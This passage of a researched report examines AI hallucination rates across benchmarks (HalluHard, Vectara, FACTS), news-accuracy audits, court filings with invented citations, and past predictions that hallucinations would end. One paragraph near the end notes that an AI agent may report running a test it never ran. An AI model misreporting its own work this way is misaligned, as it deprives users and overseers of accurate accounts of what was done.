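| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus's average hallucination rate, with nearly all of the improvement in research and medicine. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on law and Opus slightly worse on coding, but both differences could be due to chance with samples of this size.

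The rates without search are high partly because the models had to cite sources. They had to recall each reference from memory, and a correct statement with a misremembered source fails. The 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of what Opus wrote was false, and some of the fall to 30% came from Opus finding proper sources for statements that were already true.

On research questions, the two checks give separate results. The last column below is the overall rate minus the share of claims whose source failed the existence check, which leaves the claims that cited a real source that didn't support them:

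| Model | Source doesn't exist as cited | Content unsupported | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | about 45% |
| – with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | about 23% |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | 28.1% | 73.8% | about 47% |
| – with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | about 46% |

With search, both models cited far fewer nonexistent sources. Opus also made half as many unsupported claims about real sources, but GPT-5.2 made almost as many as before, so its improvement came almost entirely from inventing or garbling fewer references.

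The errors that remain with web search are harder for a reader to spot. On research questions, checking only whether each source existed would have caught about 37% of GPT-5.2's errors without search and 12% with it. For Opus, the share falls from 46% to 24%.

Part of the problem may be easy to fix, because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. They could therefore cite a paper without having seen its full text. Fan and colleagues also found that Claude cited more encyclopedic pages and GPT more research papers, which probably explains some of the gap between the two. The researchers expect better search tools and more computation to reduce this kind of error, but think obscure facts will remain difficult because new ones keep appearing.

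The checker is a retrieval system too and can make the same mistakes. To test it, two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims from ten research answers. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether a source supported a claim, and the checker agreed with their joint verdict 87.9% of the time. If all of the checker's mistakes were in the same direction, Opus's 29.5% could be as low as 17% or as high as 42%. Either figure would still be a large drop from 83.9%.

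The standard is also strict. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source only partly supports it, and in law, a correct case cited with the wrong page number also counts. So the 30% includes errors that would matter little to many readers and some that could mislead a court or a doctor.

### Larger and newer models without search

HalluHard also covers several sizes of model from the same developer:

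| Model, without search | Average | Law | Coding | Research | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1% | 77.3% | 71.0% | 96.9% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.9% | 63.5% | 54.7% | 92.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 52.8% | 50.3% | 91.1% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8% | 46.4% | 36.8% | 79.4% | 72.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 92.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.6% | 51.8% | 37.2% | 87.3% | 86.1% |
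| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 44.8% | 25.7% | 84.0% | 85.6% |

The larger models hallucinated less on average, but the gains were uneven. From GPT-5-nano to GPT-5, the rate fell by about 25 points in law and 21 in coding, but by only 6 in research and 3 in medicine. Fan and colleagues describe a consistent reduction in every field, but GPT-5 was no better than GPT-5-mini on medical guidelines. The uneven gains fit the earlier evidence that extra size helps least with the rarest facts, since well-known cases and common programming functions appear in many documents, while the detailed contents of a paper or guideline may appear in only one.

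GPT-5.2, released four months after GPT-5, cut the average hallucination rate by 13 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5. Across developers, model size doesn't predict the rate well. Kimi K2 Thinking, a version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, averaged 80.1%, slightly worse than Claude Haiku 4.5. GLM-4.7, another open-weight reasoning model, averaged 77.1%. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* suggests that developers may have tuned these models for other benchmarks, but the HalluHard results can't confirm it. Google's Gemini 3 Pro averaged 61.9%, close to Opus.

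All of these models date from August to December 2025. Fan and colleagues didn't test search with the open-weight models, whose interfaces didn't include it, or with Gemini, because their checker couldn't open the links it returned. Their results therefore can't show whether larger models also make better use of search.

### Summaries of a supplied document

If a user supplies the document, the system doesn't have to find it, but it still has to make only claims that the document supports. Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, has ranked models on this since 2023. For its original leaderboard, Vectara gave each model passages to summarise and used its own detection model, HHEM, to look for claims that the passages didn't support. The 1.4% rate reported for GPT-5 comes from this test.

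Vectara later replaced the passages with a richer and harder set because the leading models' scores had become so similar. A higher rate on the newer set therefore doesn't show that a model has become less faithful to its sources.

The choice of judge matters as well. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes FaithJudge, which Vectara developed because of the limitations of existing detectors. It is a language model that receives examples of hallucinations marked by people before it judges a new answer. It also covers question answering and writing text from data, as well as summaries. These are some of the rates in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), all for models released in 2024 or the first half of 2025:

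| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 11.9% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 12.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.4% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 20.7% |

Even the lowest of these rates is more than four times the 1.4% for GPT-5 on the original test. The models, tasks and judges all differ, so comparing the two rates can't show which difference matters most. But it shows that a rate of 1% or 2% on short summaries is a poor guide to how often a model makes claims its documents don't support when it does other tasks.

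Bigger models have no clear advantage here. Gemini 2.5 Flash did slightly better than the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Mistral Small beat a Qwen model with three times as many parameters. This is probably because the facts are already in the prompt, so a large store of knowledge is of little use. That knowledge may even raise the hallucination rate if a model adds true background that the document lacks.

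Vectara sells products that reduce hallucination, and a leaderboard on which every model hallucinates helps advertise them. This doesn't invalidate its results, but small differences between models shouldn't carry much weight when the same company chooses the documents and builds the automatic judge.

### FACTS and the problem of unhelpful answers

A model can avoid unsupported claims by saying very little. To address this, judges in Google DeepMind's original FACTS Grounding test first decide whether an answer is eligible, and then whether the document supports it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) requires long answers that follow the user's specific request, so copying one safe sentence from the document isn't enough.

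The original test had 1,719 examples from fields such as medicine, law and finance, with documents of up to 32,000 tokens, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). It excluded tasks that needed creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning. Three models from different developers, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged the answers, which limits the effect of any one judge's bias toward its own developer. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the highest initial score, 83.6%, so about one in six of its answers failed even though the document was in the prompt.

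In December 2025, Google DeepMind made this test part of a larger set. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) combines four scores, for questions about images, questions answered from memory, questions answered with a search tool, and answers based on a supplied document. The document test has new judges, so its scores aren't directly comparable with scores from the original version. The drop in errors that Google announced for Gemini 3 Pro was on the questions answered from memory, not on this test.

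Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google built the test and a Google model leads it. It also notes safeguards, including private questions, outside data sources and a published method. These reduce the risk of a model learning the answers, but Google still chose which skills count toward the combined score.

Scores also become harder to interpret as models gain tools. AIMultiple's *AI Hallucination* describes a test that gives models claims about a figure never discussed in a long transcript. Most of the models had the transcript in their prompts, but Claude Fable 5 received an 850,000-token file and searched it with the tools in Claude Code, so its result reflects the search software as well as the model, as AIMultiple acknowledges.

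### Longer answers and longer conversations

Reasoning lowered hallucination rates for some models in HalluHard but not others. Without search, it cut GPT-5's average from 71.8% to 64.8% and GPT-5.2's from 58.8% to 53.8%. The average for DeepSeek's model rose slightly with reasoning, from 75.8% to 76.8%. In coding, reasoning helped GPT-5 overall, but its error rate in Python rose from 28.7% to 34.7%.

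Fan and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning on legal questions:

| Model and reasoning effort | Hallucination rate | Claims extracted | Different sources cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 46.4% | 1,267 | 647 |
| GPT-5.2, low | 28.8% | 1,449 | 798 |
| GPT-5.2, medium | 33.5% | 1,472 | 882 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 25.7% | 1,477 | 920 |
| Opus 4.5, low | 46.2% | 1,184 | 734 |
| Opus 4.5, medium | 44.7% | 1,389 | 895 |
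| Opus 4.5, high | 44.8% | 1,454 | 1,073 |

Both models made more claims and cited more sources when they reasoned for longer. Fan and colleagues argue that this creates more opportunities for error, but the share of wrong claims didn't rise steadily for either model.

Opus's rate was slightly lower at high effort than at low effort, but the rates and claim counts imply that its unsupported claims rose from about 550 to 650 across 300 answers. Its supported claims also increased. GPT-5.2's unsupported claims fell from about 590 without reasoning to 380 at high effort. These counts include at most five claims per answer. Nearly all of the high-effort answers reached that limit, so the longest answers may contain many more errors than the counts show.

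In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates also rose over the three turns of a conversation. Each new answer draws on the whole exchange, including the model's own mistakes. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references (20%) in later answers. Opus repeated 10 of 256 (4%), and most of the other models repeated less than 10%.

This much repetition probably can't explain the whole increase. Follow-up questions were meant to be specific and build on the previous answers, so later questions may have been harder. In coding, the follow-ups usually narrowed the task from building a program to fixing one function, and the error rate fell from turn to turn.

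## Fabrications recorded in courts, news, research and agents' reports

Benchmarks don't show how often the chatbots people use every day make things up, or how often readers miss the errors. Audits come closer because testers ask a chatbot a known number of questions and count the bad answers, which gives a rate. Incident counts, such as lists of court filings that cite invented cases, include only the failures somebody noticed. Nobody can turn such a count into a rate without knowing how many answers were sound.

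Audits of chatbots' answers about news suggest some improvement since late 2024, although chatbots now almost never decline to answer. Over a similar period, the best-known count of court cases involving AI fabrications has grown more than fourteenfold. Both can be true because incidents can increase as more people use chatbots, even if each answer is less likely to be wrong.

### News answers rated by journalists

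In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC led the study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, coordinated it. The questions came from real audiences and included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" and "Is Türkiye in the EU?" Each prompt also asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

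Journalists rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion, and checked whether the assistant had falsely attributed opinions to the broadcaster. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers.

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
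| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives 45% as the share of the time that assistants misrepresent the news. This overstates the finding, because an answer could fail for having no links or too little context. Gemini's sourcing problems also raised the average considerably, and the other three assistants had significant issues in about 34% of their answers.

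The share of answers with significant accuracy problems, 20%, is closer to a hallucination rate, and it was between 18% and 22% for every assistant. But it includes answers that were out of date. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini named Francis as the current pope, though he had died a month earlier and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer.

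Quotations are a better test of invention because they can be checked word for word against the source. Of the 1,053 answers that quoted someone directly, 12% had significant problems with the quotations, or roughly 5% of all the answers. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. When asked about a strike by refuse workers in Birmingham, Perplexity gave two quotations that the BBC couldn't find anywhere and reworded a third, which it listed under "Key Quotes".

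The rate also depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the Myanmar death toll, which kept changing, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. An audit with more questions about breaking news would have given a higher overall figure for the same assistants.

### Whether news answers have improved

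The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, so it could compare its own results from the two rounds:

| Share of BBC answers with a significant issue | December 2024 | May–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 51% | 37% |
| Accuracy | 31% | 25% |
| Context | 22% | 13% |
| Opinion presented as fact | 12% | 3% |

The earlier round had 362 answers and the later one had 237. If the answers were independent, the 14-point fall in the first row is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 6-point fall in accuracy problems could be. Most of the clear progress was therefore in presentation rather than accuracy.

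Gemini improved most on accuracy, with significant problems falling from 46% of its answers to 25%. ChatGPT didn't improve, but it ran on GPT-4o in both rounds, so its result is weak evidence about newer models. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which may have hidden some progress.

The assistants refused 3% of the questions in the first BBC round but only 0.5% of the 3,113 questions in the international study. Journalists complained that the assistants rarely expressed doubt. Two NASA astronauts had spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, but when the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked why they had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film.

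In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Markowska (2026) reports in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* that Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership-research body, repeated the study in Polish and presented similar results in January 2026. This supports the view that the problems weren't confined to particular languages, but it doesn't show a trend.

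More recently, the British fact-checkers at Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, which would make about 7,700 answers. They published the results in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. According to *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, the chatbots usually answered correctly and resisted well-established misinformation.

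The chatbots' mistakes were often outdated answers. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked when England last won a major football trophy, several chatbots correctly answered 2025 on some days but answered 2022 on others. Someone who asked only once would have had no way to tell whether the answer was correct.

Gemini also gave a figure that it had calculated itself. Asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and correctly subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July, but did not subtract those on 1 August itself. A search would not have exposed this error as easily as it would an invented book title.

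### Repeating other people's falsehoods

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, runs a narrower test. According to tportal's *Istraživanje pokazalo*, a Croatian news report, NewsGuard's researchers put each of ten false claims circulating online to a chatbot in three ways. One prompt is a neutral question, one is worded as if the claim were true, and one is meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot can debunk the claim, repeat it or decline to answer.

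NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the claims 18% of the time in August 2024 and 35% in August 2025, while the share of prompts they declined fell from 31% to zero. It blamed web search, which had made the chatbots readier to answer but also exposed them to unreliable sites. An audit from the middle of that year, described by Sadeghi (2025), in *Monthly AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots*, complicates this account:

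| Audit | Repeated | Declined | Debunked | Repeated, as a share of prompts not debunked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% | 37% |
| December 2024 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 65% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% | 100% |

The last column, which is equivalent to the hallucination rate on a closed-book test, rose to 100% because no chatbot declined to answer in August 2025. But the chatbots also debunked more claims than they had a year earlier, and NewsGuard (2025) points out that repeated claims and refusals together fell from 49% to 35%. Users were therefore more likely to get the truth in 2025, but those who believed every answer were also more likely to be misled.

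The middle row doesn't fit the idea that falsehoods simply replaced refusals. Between August and December 2024, repeated false claims rose by 22 percentage points while refusals fell by only 9. Between December 2024 and August 2025, refusals fell by another 22 points, but repeated false claims also fell by 5 and debunks rose by 27. The "nearly doubled" headline is therefore largely due to an unusually good starting month or an unusually easy set of claims.

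In January 2026 the rate was a little over 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). Counting from December 2024, this is the second decline in a row, but it is weak evidence of progress because there have been so few audits and the list of chatbots was slightly different in 2026. Each of the ten claims accounts for a tenth of the prompts, so one unusually convincing hoax could raise the rate by up to ten percentage points.

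Individual chatbots differed far more than the averages did. Euronews (2025) reports August 2025 rates ranging from 10% for Claude and 17% for Gemini to 40% for ChatGPT and 57% for Inflection's Pi. With 30 prompts per chatbot, Claude's rate represents three answers and Pi's represents seventeen. That gap is too wide to be explained by chance, but Claude and Gemini differ by only two answers.

A chatbot that repeats a hoax from a website is passing on a false claim rather than inventing one. Six of the chatbots stated as fact that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The story came from a fake version of a Romanian news site, with AI-generated audio of Grosu's voice. Even a model that could perfectly identify the limits of its own knowledge could make this error, because it comes from misjudging the source.

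*AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) describes a 2026 test by NPR and NewsGuard, which wrote 30 questions around false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot rejected the premise.

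Overall, the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They also failed less often than the search engines, although a search engine counted as failing only if all the relevant links on its first page were false. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the ordinary links. Google objected that such questions are rare in normal use. That objection is fair, and it also applies to NewsGuard's audits.

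### Legal research tools and court filings

Some commercial legal research tools search a database of real cases before answering. Varun Magesh and colleagues tested leading products in 2024 and found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). In the later HalluHard tests, about a third of the legal claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made with web search failed the check. The two results don't show a trend, because Claude is a general-purpose model and the tests were different.

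For court filings, the main record is a public database that the French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains. It lists court decisions in which a party relied on invented material, usually fake citations. The totals come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025), Los Angeles Times' *How a custody fight over an old dog* (2026) and Vaquill (2026):

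| Date | Cases listed | Added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 | – |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 | 2.8 |
| 27 March 2026 (approximate) | 1,174 | 4.8 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | 5.1 |

The database grew much faster in early 2026 than in late 2025, but the pace has barely changed since. Of the 2,184 cases, 1,492 are from the United States. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) counts 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025.

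The database relies on contributors, and a case appears only after someone has spotted the problem and a court has written about it. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, told the Los Angeles Times that thousands of cases may have escaped notice. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth, since people would then also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. But if a judge missed a fake citation in 2023, there may be no decision that mentions it.

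Some fabrications go unnoticed by everyone involved for a while. In a California dispute over custody of a Labrador, one lawyer cited two nonexistent cases, and the opposing firm copied them into its own filings, including a draft order that the judge signed. Judges' staff have also relied on fabricated material. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court took a Mississippi case away from a judge in October 2026, after a clerk used an AI tool to draft an order that cited a nonexistent decision and statements from fictitious people.

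### Why cases can multiply while the error rate falls

The number of recorded cases depends on four things:

recorded cases = filings drafted with AI × share with invented material × share filed uncorrected × share that a court records

Only the second is a property of the model. If ten times as many people use chatbots and the error rate falls to a third, the number of errors still rises by a factor of 10 × ⅓, or about 3.3. Suppose, hypothetically, that nobody corrects the drafts and that courts get better at noticing:

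| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share with invented material | 3% | 1% |
| Filings with invented material | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that a court records | 5% | 10% |
| Recorded cases | 150 | 1,000 |

Recorded cases rise almost sevenfold, even though each filing is a third as likely to contain a fabrication. A worse model with fewer users could produce the same total, so the growth of Charlotin's database is not evidence that models have improved or worsened.

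Who uses the chatbots also matters. Legal Reader cites an analysis by LawDistrict in which people without a lawyer accounted for 60% of the American cases. They may not know that a chatbot can invent a precedent. If more of them start using chatbots, the third term in the formula rises even if the models stay the same. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that Charlotin's data suggests specialised legal tools are more reliable than general chatbots. The tools may be more reliable, but their users are mostly professionals, who may be fewer in number and more likely to check the output.

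The proportion of each type of error may be more informative than the total, because it doesn't depend on the number of users, though it still depends on which errors courts notice. Of 3,609 errors that LawDistrict reviewed, 53% were citations of nonexistent cases, 26% misdescribed real cases and 20% were false quotations. If search tools are reducing invented sources faster than unsupported claims, as the HalluHard results suggest, the share of nonexistent cases should shrink over time.

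Growing use of chatbots for news could also outweigh a fall in their error rate, though on a smaller scale. The share of people who get news from chatbots each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. If each user asked as many questions as before and the rate of serious inaccuracies fell from 31% to 25%, as in the BBC's two rounds, the number of seriously inaccurate answers would still rise by about 15%.

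### References in research and agents' accounts of their work

Counting affected research papers can also hide a fall in the error rate, because a single invented reference is enough for a paper to be counted. If an author takes 40 references from a chatbot without checking them, and each has an independent 7% chance of being invented, the paper has a 95% chance of containing at least one. At 1% per reference, the chance is still 33%. A sevenfold drop in the error rate would therefore reduce the number of affected papers by a factor of less than three.

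An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, may report running a test that it never ran. This is a hallucination in the document-based sense, because the agent's record of actions doesn't support the claim. An auditor can calculate how often this happens by comparing reports with those records, but a user who sees only the report can't, and may have delegated the task to avoid doing the checks.

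Similar misplaced trust led to a fine in Louisiana in May 2026. A law clerk had found fabricated quotations in a brief that a lawyer had written with Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it through because he or she believed it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them.

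## Predictions that hallucinations would end, checked against the record

Between 2023 and 2026, several technology executives predicted that hallucinations would soon end or nearly end, and one announced that they had. None of the optimistic forecasts whose deadlines have passed came true in the ordinary sense of its words. The sceptics' predictions were more accurate, partly because most sceptics predicted only that some hallucinations would remain.

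### Forecasts for 2023 to 2025

In June 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he expected to get the problem of hallucinations to "a much, much better place" in "a year and a half, two years", and that "at that point we won't still talk about these" (O'Brien, 2023, *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will…*).

That put his deadline between December 2024 and June 2025. The first part of the forecast is defensible if web search counts, since The Decoder reports that GPT-4o with search scored 90% on SimpleQA. Without search, OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, got 75% of the same questions wrong. The second part was wrong, because people were still arguing about the problem on 4 June 2025 in Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), where one defender of the technology said that o3 hallucinates more because it takes "more swings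 at the plate". That September, OpenAI wrote that hallucinations "persist even in state-of-the-art systems".

Forecasters were also too optimistic. In the month of Altman's visit, the forecasting site Metaculus opened the question *Will OpenAI release an LLM product or API that hallucinates 5x less* (2023). The comparison was with the original GPT-4, and the deadline was 30 June 2025. The community forecast was still 80% in December 2024. It had dropped to 10% by the end, and the question resolved No. The community scored −85.7, about the same as a constant forecast of 72%, on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.

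In June 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the start-up Inflection AI, wrote that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025", according to Crovitz in *AI gets accurate*. The scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus offered to bet him $25,000 that he was wrong. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition of "largely eliminated" allowed a model to be wrong 20% of the time.

Even with that generous limit, whether Suleyman was right depends on the date and the test. In the BBC's test of December 2024, 31% of chatbots' answers about news had significant accuracy problems, so he was wrong if "by 2025" meant the start of the year. In the international study of mid-2025, the figure was 20%, almost exactly at his limit. GPT-5's error rate was 44% when it answered SimpleQA from memory, far above the limit, but only 1.4% when it summarised short passages.

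Suleyman's later statements suggest he didn't consider the problem solved. At Davos in January 2024, he said he thought of what others called hallucinations "more as creativity", according to the World Economic Forum's *How to trust technology* (2024). Looking ahead to 2025 in *Agents of action*, he predicted "enormous progress" on hallucinations but called them "still a critical blocker" to wide adoption.

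Others set shorter deadlines. Marcus says that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, offered in 2023 to bet any sum that hallucinations would disappear within three months, then declined when Marcus proposed $100,000. The Star's *Generative AI's most prominent sceptic doubles down* (2025) gives only Marcus's side of the story. Fortune's *AI hallucinations will be solvable within a year, ex-Google AI researcher says* (2024) reports a prediction that Raza Habib, a former Google researcher, made in April 2024. Habib claimed only that hallucinations would be solvable within a year, and the later experiments on training models to abstain give that claim some support, but no developer had solved the problem by April 2025.

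Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024. NewsGuard's audits found that chatbots repeated false claims more often in December 2024 than in August. In 2023, NewsGuard had got ChatGPT and Google's Bard to spread between 80% and 98% of a sample of falsehoods. There may have been progress since then, but that test was separate from the audits.

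### Huang's two statements

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was more cautious at first. ITC.ua (2024) reported his remarks at a Hong Kong university on 25 November 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says solving AI hallucination problems is 'several years away'*, he said that people still had to decide whether an answer was hallucinated, and that the industry was "several years away" from answers "you largely trust".

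Less than fifteen months later, Huang told CNBC that AI had become "super useful, no longer hallucinating". The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang claims AI no longer hallucinates, apparently hallucinating himself* allows that he may have meant "rarely enough that it's barely noticeable". The literal claim was false. In tests published around the same time, about 30% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made with web search failed the HalluHard check. Even the weaker claim is true only for easy questions. Nvidia profits when its customers buy more computing power, which Huang recommended on both occasions.

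### Do people make more things up than models do?

In May 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a claim about current models rather than a forecast. He said that the comparison depends on how one measures hallucination, but that "AI models probably hallucinate less than humans, but they hallucinate in more surprising ways", according to Business Ghana's *AI models hallucinate less than humans*. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) describes the claim as limited to well-defined factual settings. Novyny.LIVE's *Anthropic stated that AI models "hallucinate" less than humans* notes that the claim is hard to confirm. Most benchmarks compare models with one another rather than with people.

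People certainly make plenty of errors. The usability researcher Jakob Nielsen collected some of the evidence in early 2025:

- Doctors misdiagnose about 5% of adult primary-care patients in the United States, and in one study 36% of the medication lists that hospital patients received on discharge were inaccurate.
- Lawyers who were at least 86% confident of getting the minimum result they wanted in court got it 70% of the time.
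- A 2005 study found factual errors in 61% of 3,287 stories in 14 American newspapers, with an average of three errors in each faulty story.

The newspaper figure is higher than the 20% of chatbots' news answers with significant accuracy problems, but the newspaper study also counted minor factual errors, and a story usually contains more claims than a chatbot's answer. Three errors in each of 61% of stories averages about 1.8 per story. If a story makes 50 factual claims, a number chosen only for illustration, fewer than 4% are wrong. That is well below Claude's 30% on HalluHard, although HalluHard has harder questions and a stricter standard.

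Most of these human errors also don't involve making something up. It is much stranger for a doctor to add a nonexistent drug to a list than to leave a real one off. Nielsen concludes that it is hard to say whether people or models do worse, because the studies define error in so many ways.

A fair test would give people and models the same questions, access to search and freedom to decline to answer. On SimpleQA without search, most people would know very few of the answers and would probably say so. They would then score far below GPT-5 on accuracy but give fewer wrong answers. Amodei's claim is more plausible for questions that people think they can answer, such as those about their own profession, but nobody has shown that it holds there either.

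### The sceptics' record

The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien in 2023 that the problem "isn't fixable". She gave no deadline or error rate, so no result could prove her wrong by a given date. She also predicted more specifically that even if developers made models right more often, the remaining errors would probably be obscure and harder for readers to notice. The HalluHard results on research questions support this, since most errors left after web search were unsupported claims about real sources.

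In January 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu said that there was "no quick fix" for hallucinations (Fortune, 2024). Almost three years later, none has been found.

Marcus's forecasts are easier to fulfil than they sound. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he wrote that hallucinations "will continue to haunt generative AI". They did, but he would also have been right if the error rate had fallen by 90%. For 2029, he predicts that "Pure LLMs will still hallucinate", though he allows that other architectures may do better. A single false answer from a pure LLM would confirm this. Yet in March 2026, the 16 traders on Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave it only a 67% chance, perhaps because they didn't know how it would be judged. His offers to bet were more informative than his written predictions, because a bet requires both sides to agree on terms.

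Yann LeCun's argument that errors compound in long answers can't be scored as a forecast because it doesn't specify a date or an answer length at which models must fail.

Shane Orlick, the president of the writing-tool company Jasper AI, made one of the more accurate forecasts. He told O'Brien that he didn't know whether the technology would ever be perfect but that it would probably keep getting better. His forecast fits the fall in wrong answers on closed-book tests, though some newer models have done worse than their predecessors.

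### Nielsen's straight line to zero

In *AI Hallucinations on the Decline*, Nielsen used hallucination rates from Vectara's original summarization leaderboard, which covered 102 models. He found release dates for 72 of them and size estimates for 62.

Nielsen fitted one straight line to hallucination rates by release date and another to the rates by model size, on a logarithmic scale. Rates fell by 3 percentage points a year and by 3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The first line reaches zero in February 2027 and the second at about 10 trillion parameters, a size he also expected models to reach around 2027.

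Nielsen warned that the data varied widely and that a regression line is "not a true predictor of the future". He didn't expect the rate to reach exactly zero, but he thought hallucinations would probably be insignificant in most fields by 2027. He advised companies to start projects on the assumption that models would improve.

A straight line is the wrong shape for a rate that can't go below zero. Nielsen's slope and end date imply an average rate of about 9% in February 2024 and 6% a year later. The same two figures also fit a rate that falls by a third every year:

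| February | Falls by 3 points a year | Falls by a third each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 9% | 9% |
| 2025 | 6% | 6% |
| 2026 | 3% | 4% |
| 2027 | 0% | 2.7% |
| 2028 | −3% | 1.8% |

The two versions differ little at first and would be hard to tell apart with data as scattered as Nielsen's, but only one ever reaches zero.

The agreement between his two dates is also weak confirmation. Both lines use the same leaderboard, and newer models tend to be larger, so the lines largely describe the same trend. They also describe the average model, whereas users can choose the best. OpenAI's o3-mini already had a rate of 0.8% when the average was about 6%. The average can also change because developers release more small models in one year than in another. Size doesn't reliably predict an individual model's rate either. The newsletter *User Says* points out that o1-mini beats the full o1 on a leaderboard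 for answers based on supplied text.

The largest problem is the choice of test. Nielsen's second line implies a hallucination rate of about 3% for a model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 Thinking, which is that size, had an average rate of 80% on HalluHard. Nielsen's article also cites a study in which 40% of the references from GPT-3.5 were false, compared with 29% from GPT-4, released about half a year later. A straight line through those two points would have reached zero in mid-2024, but courts have recorded well over a thousand cases of invented material since then.

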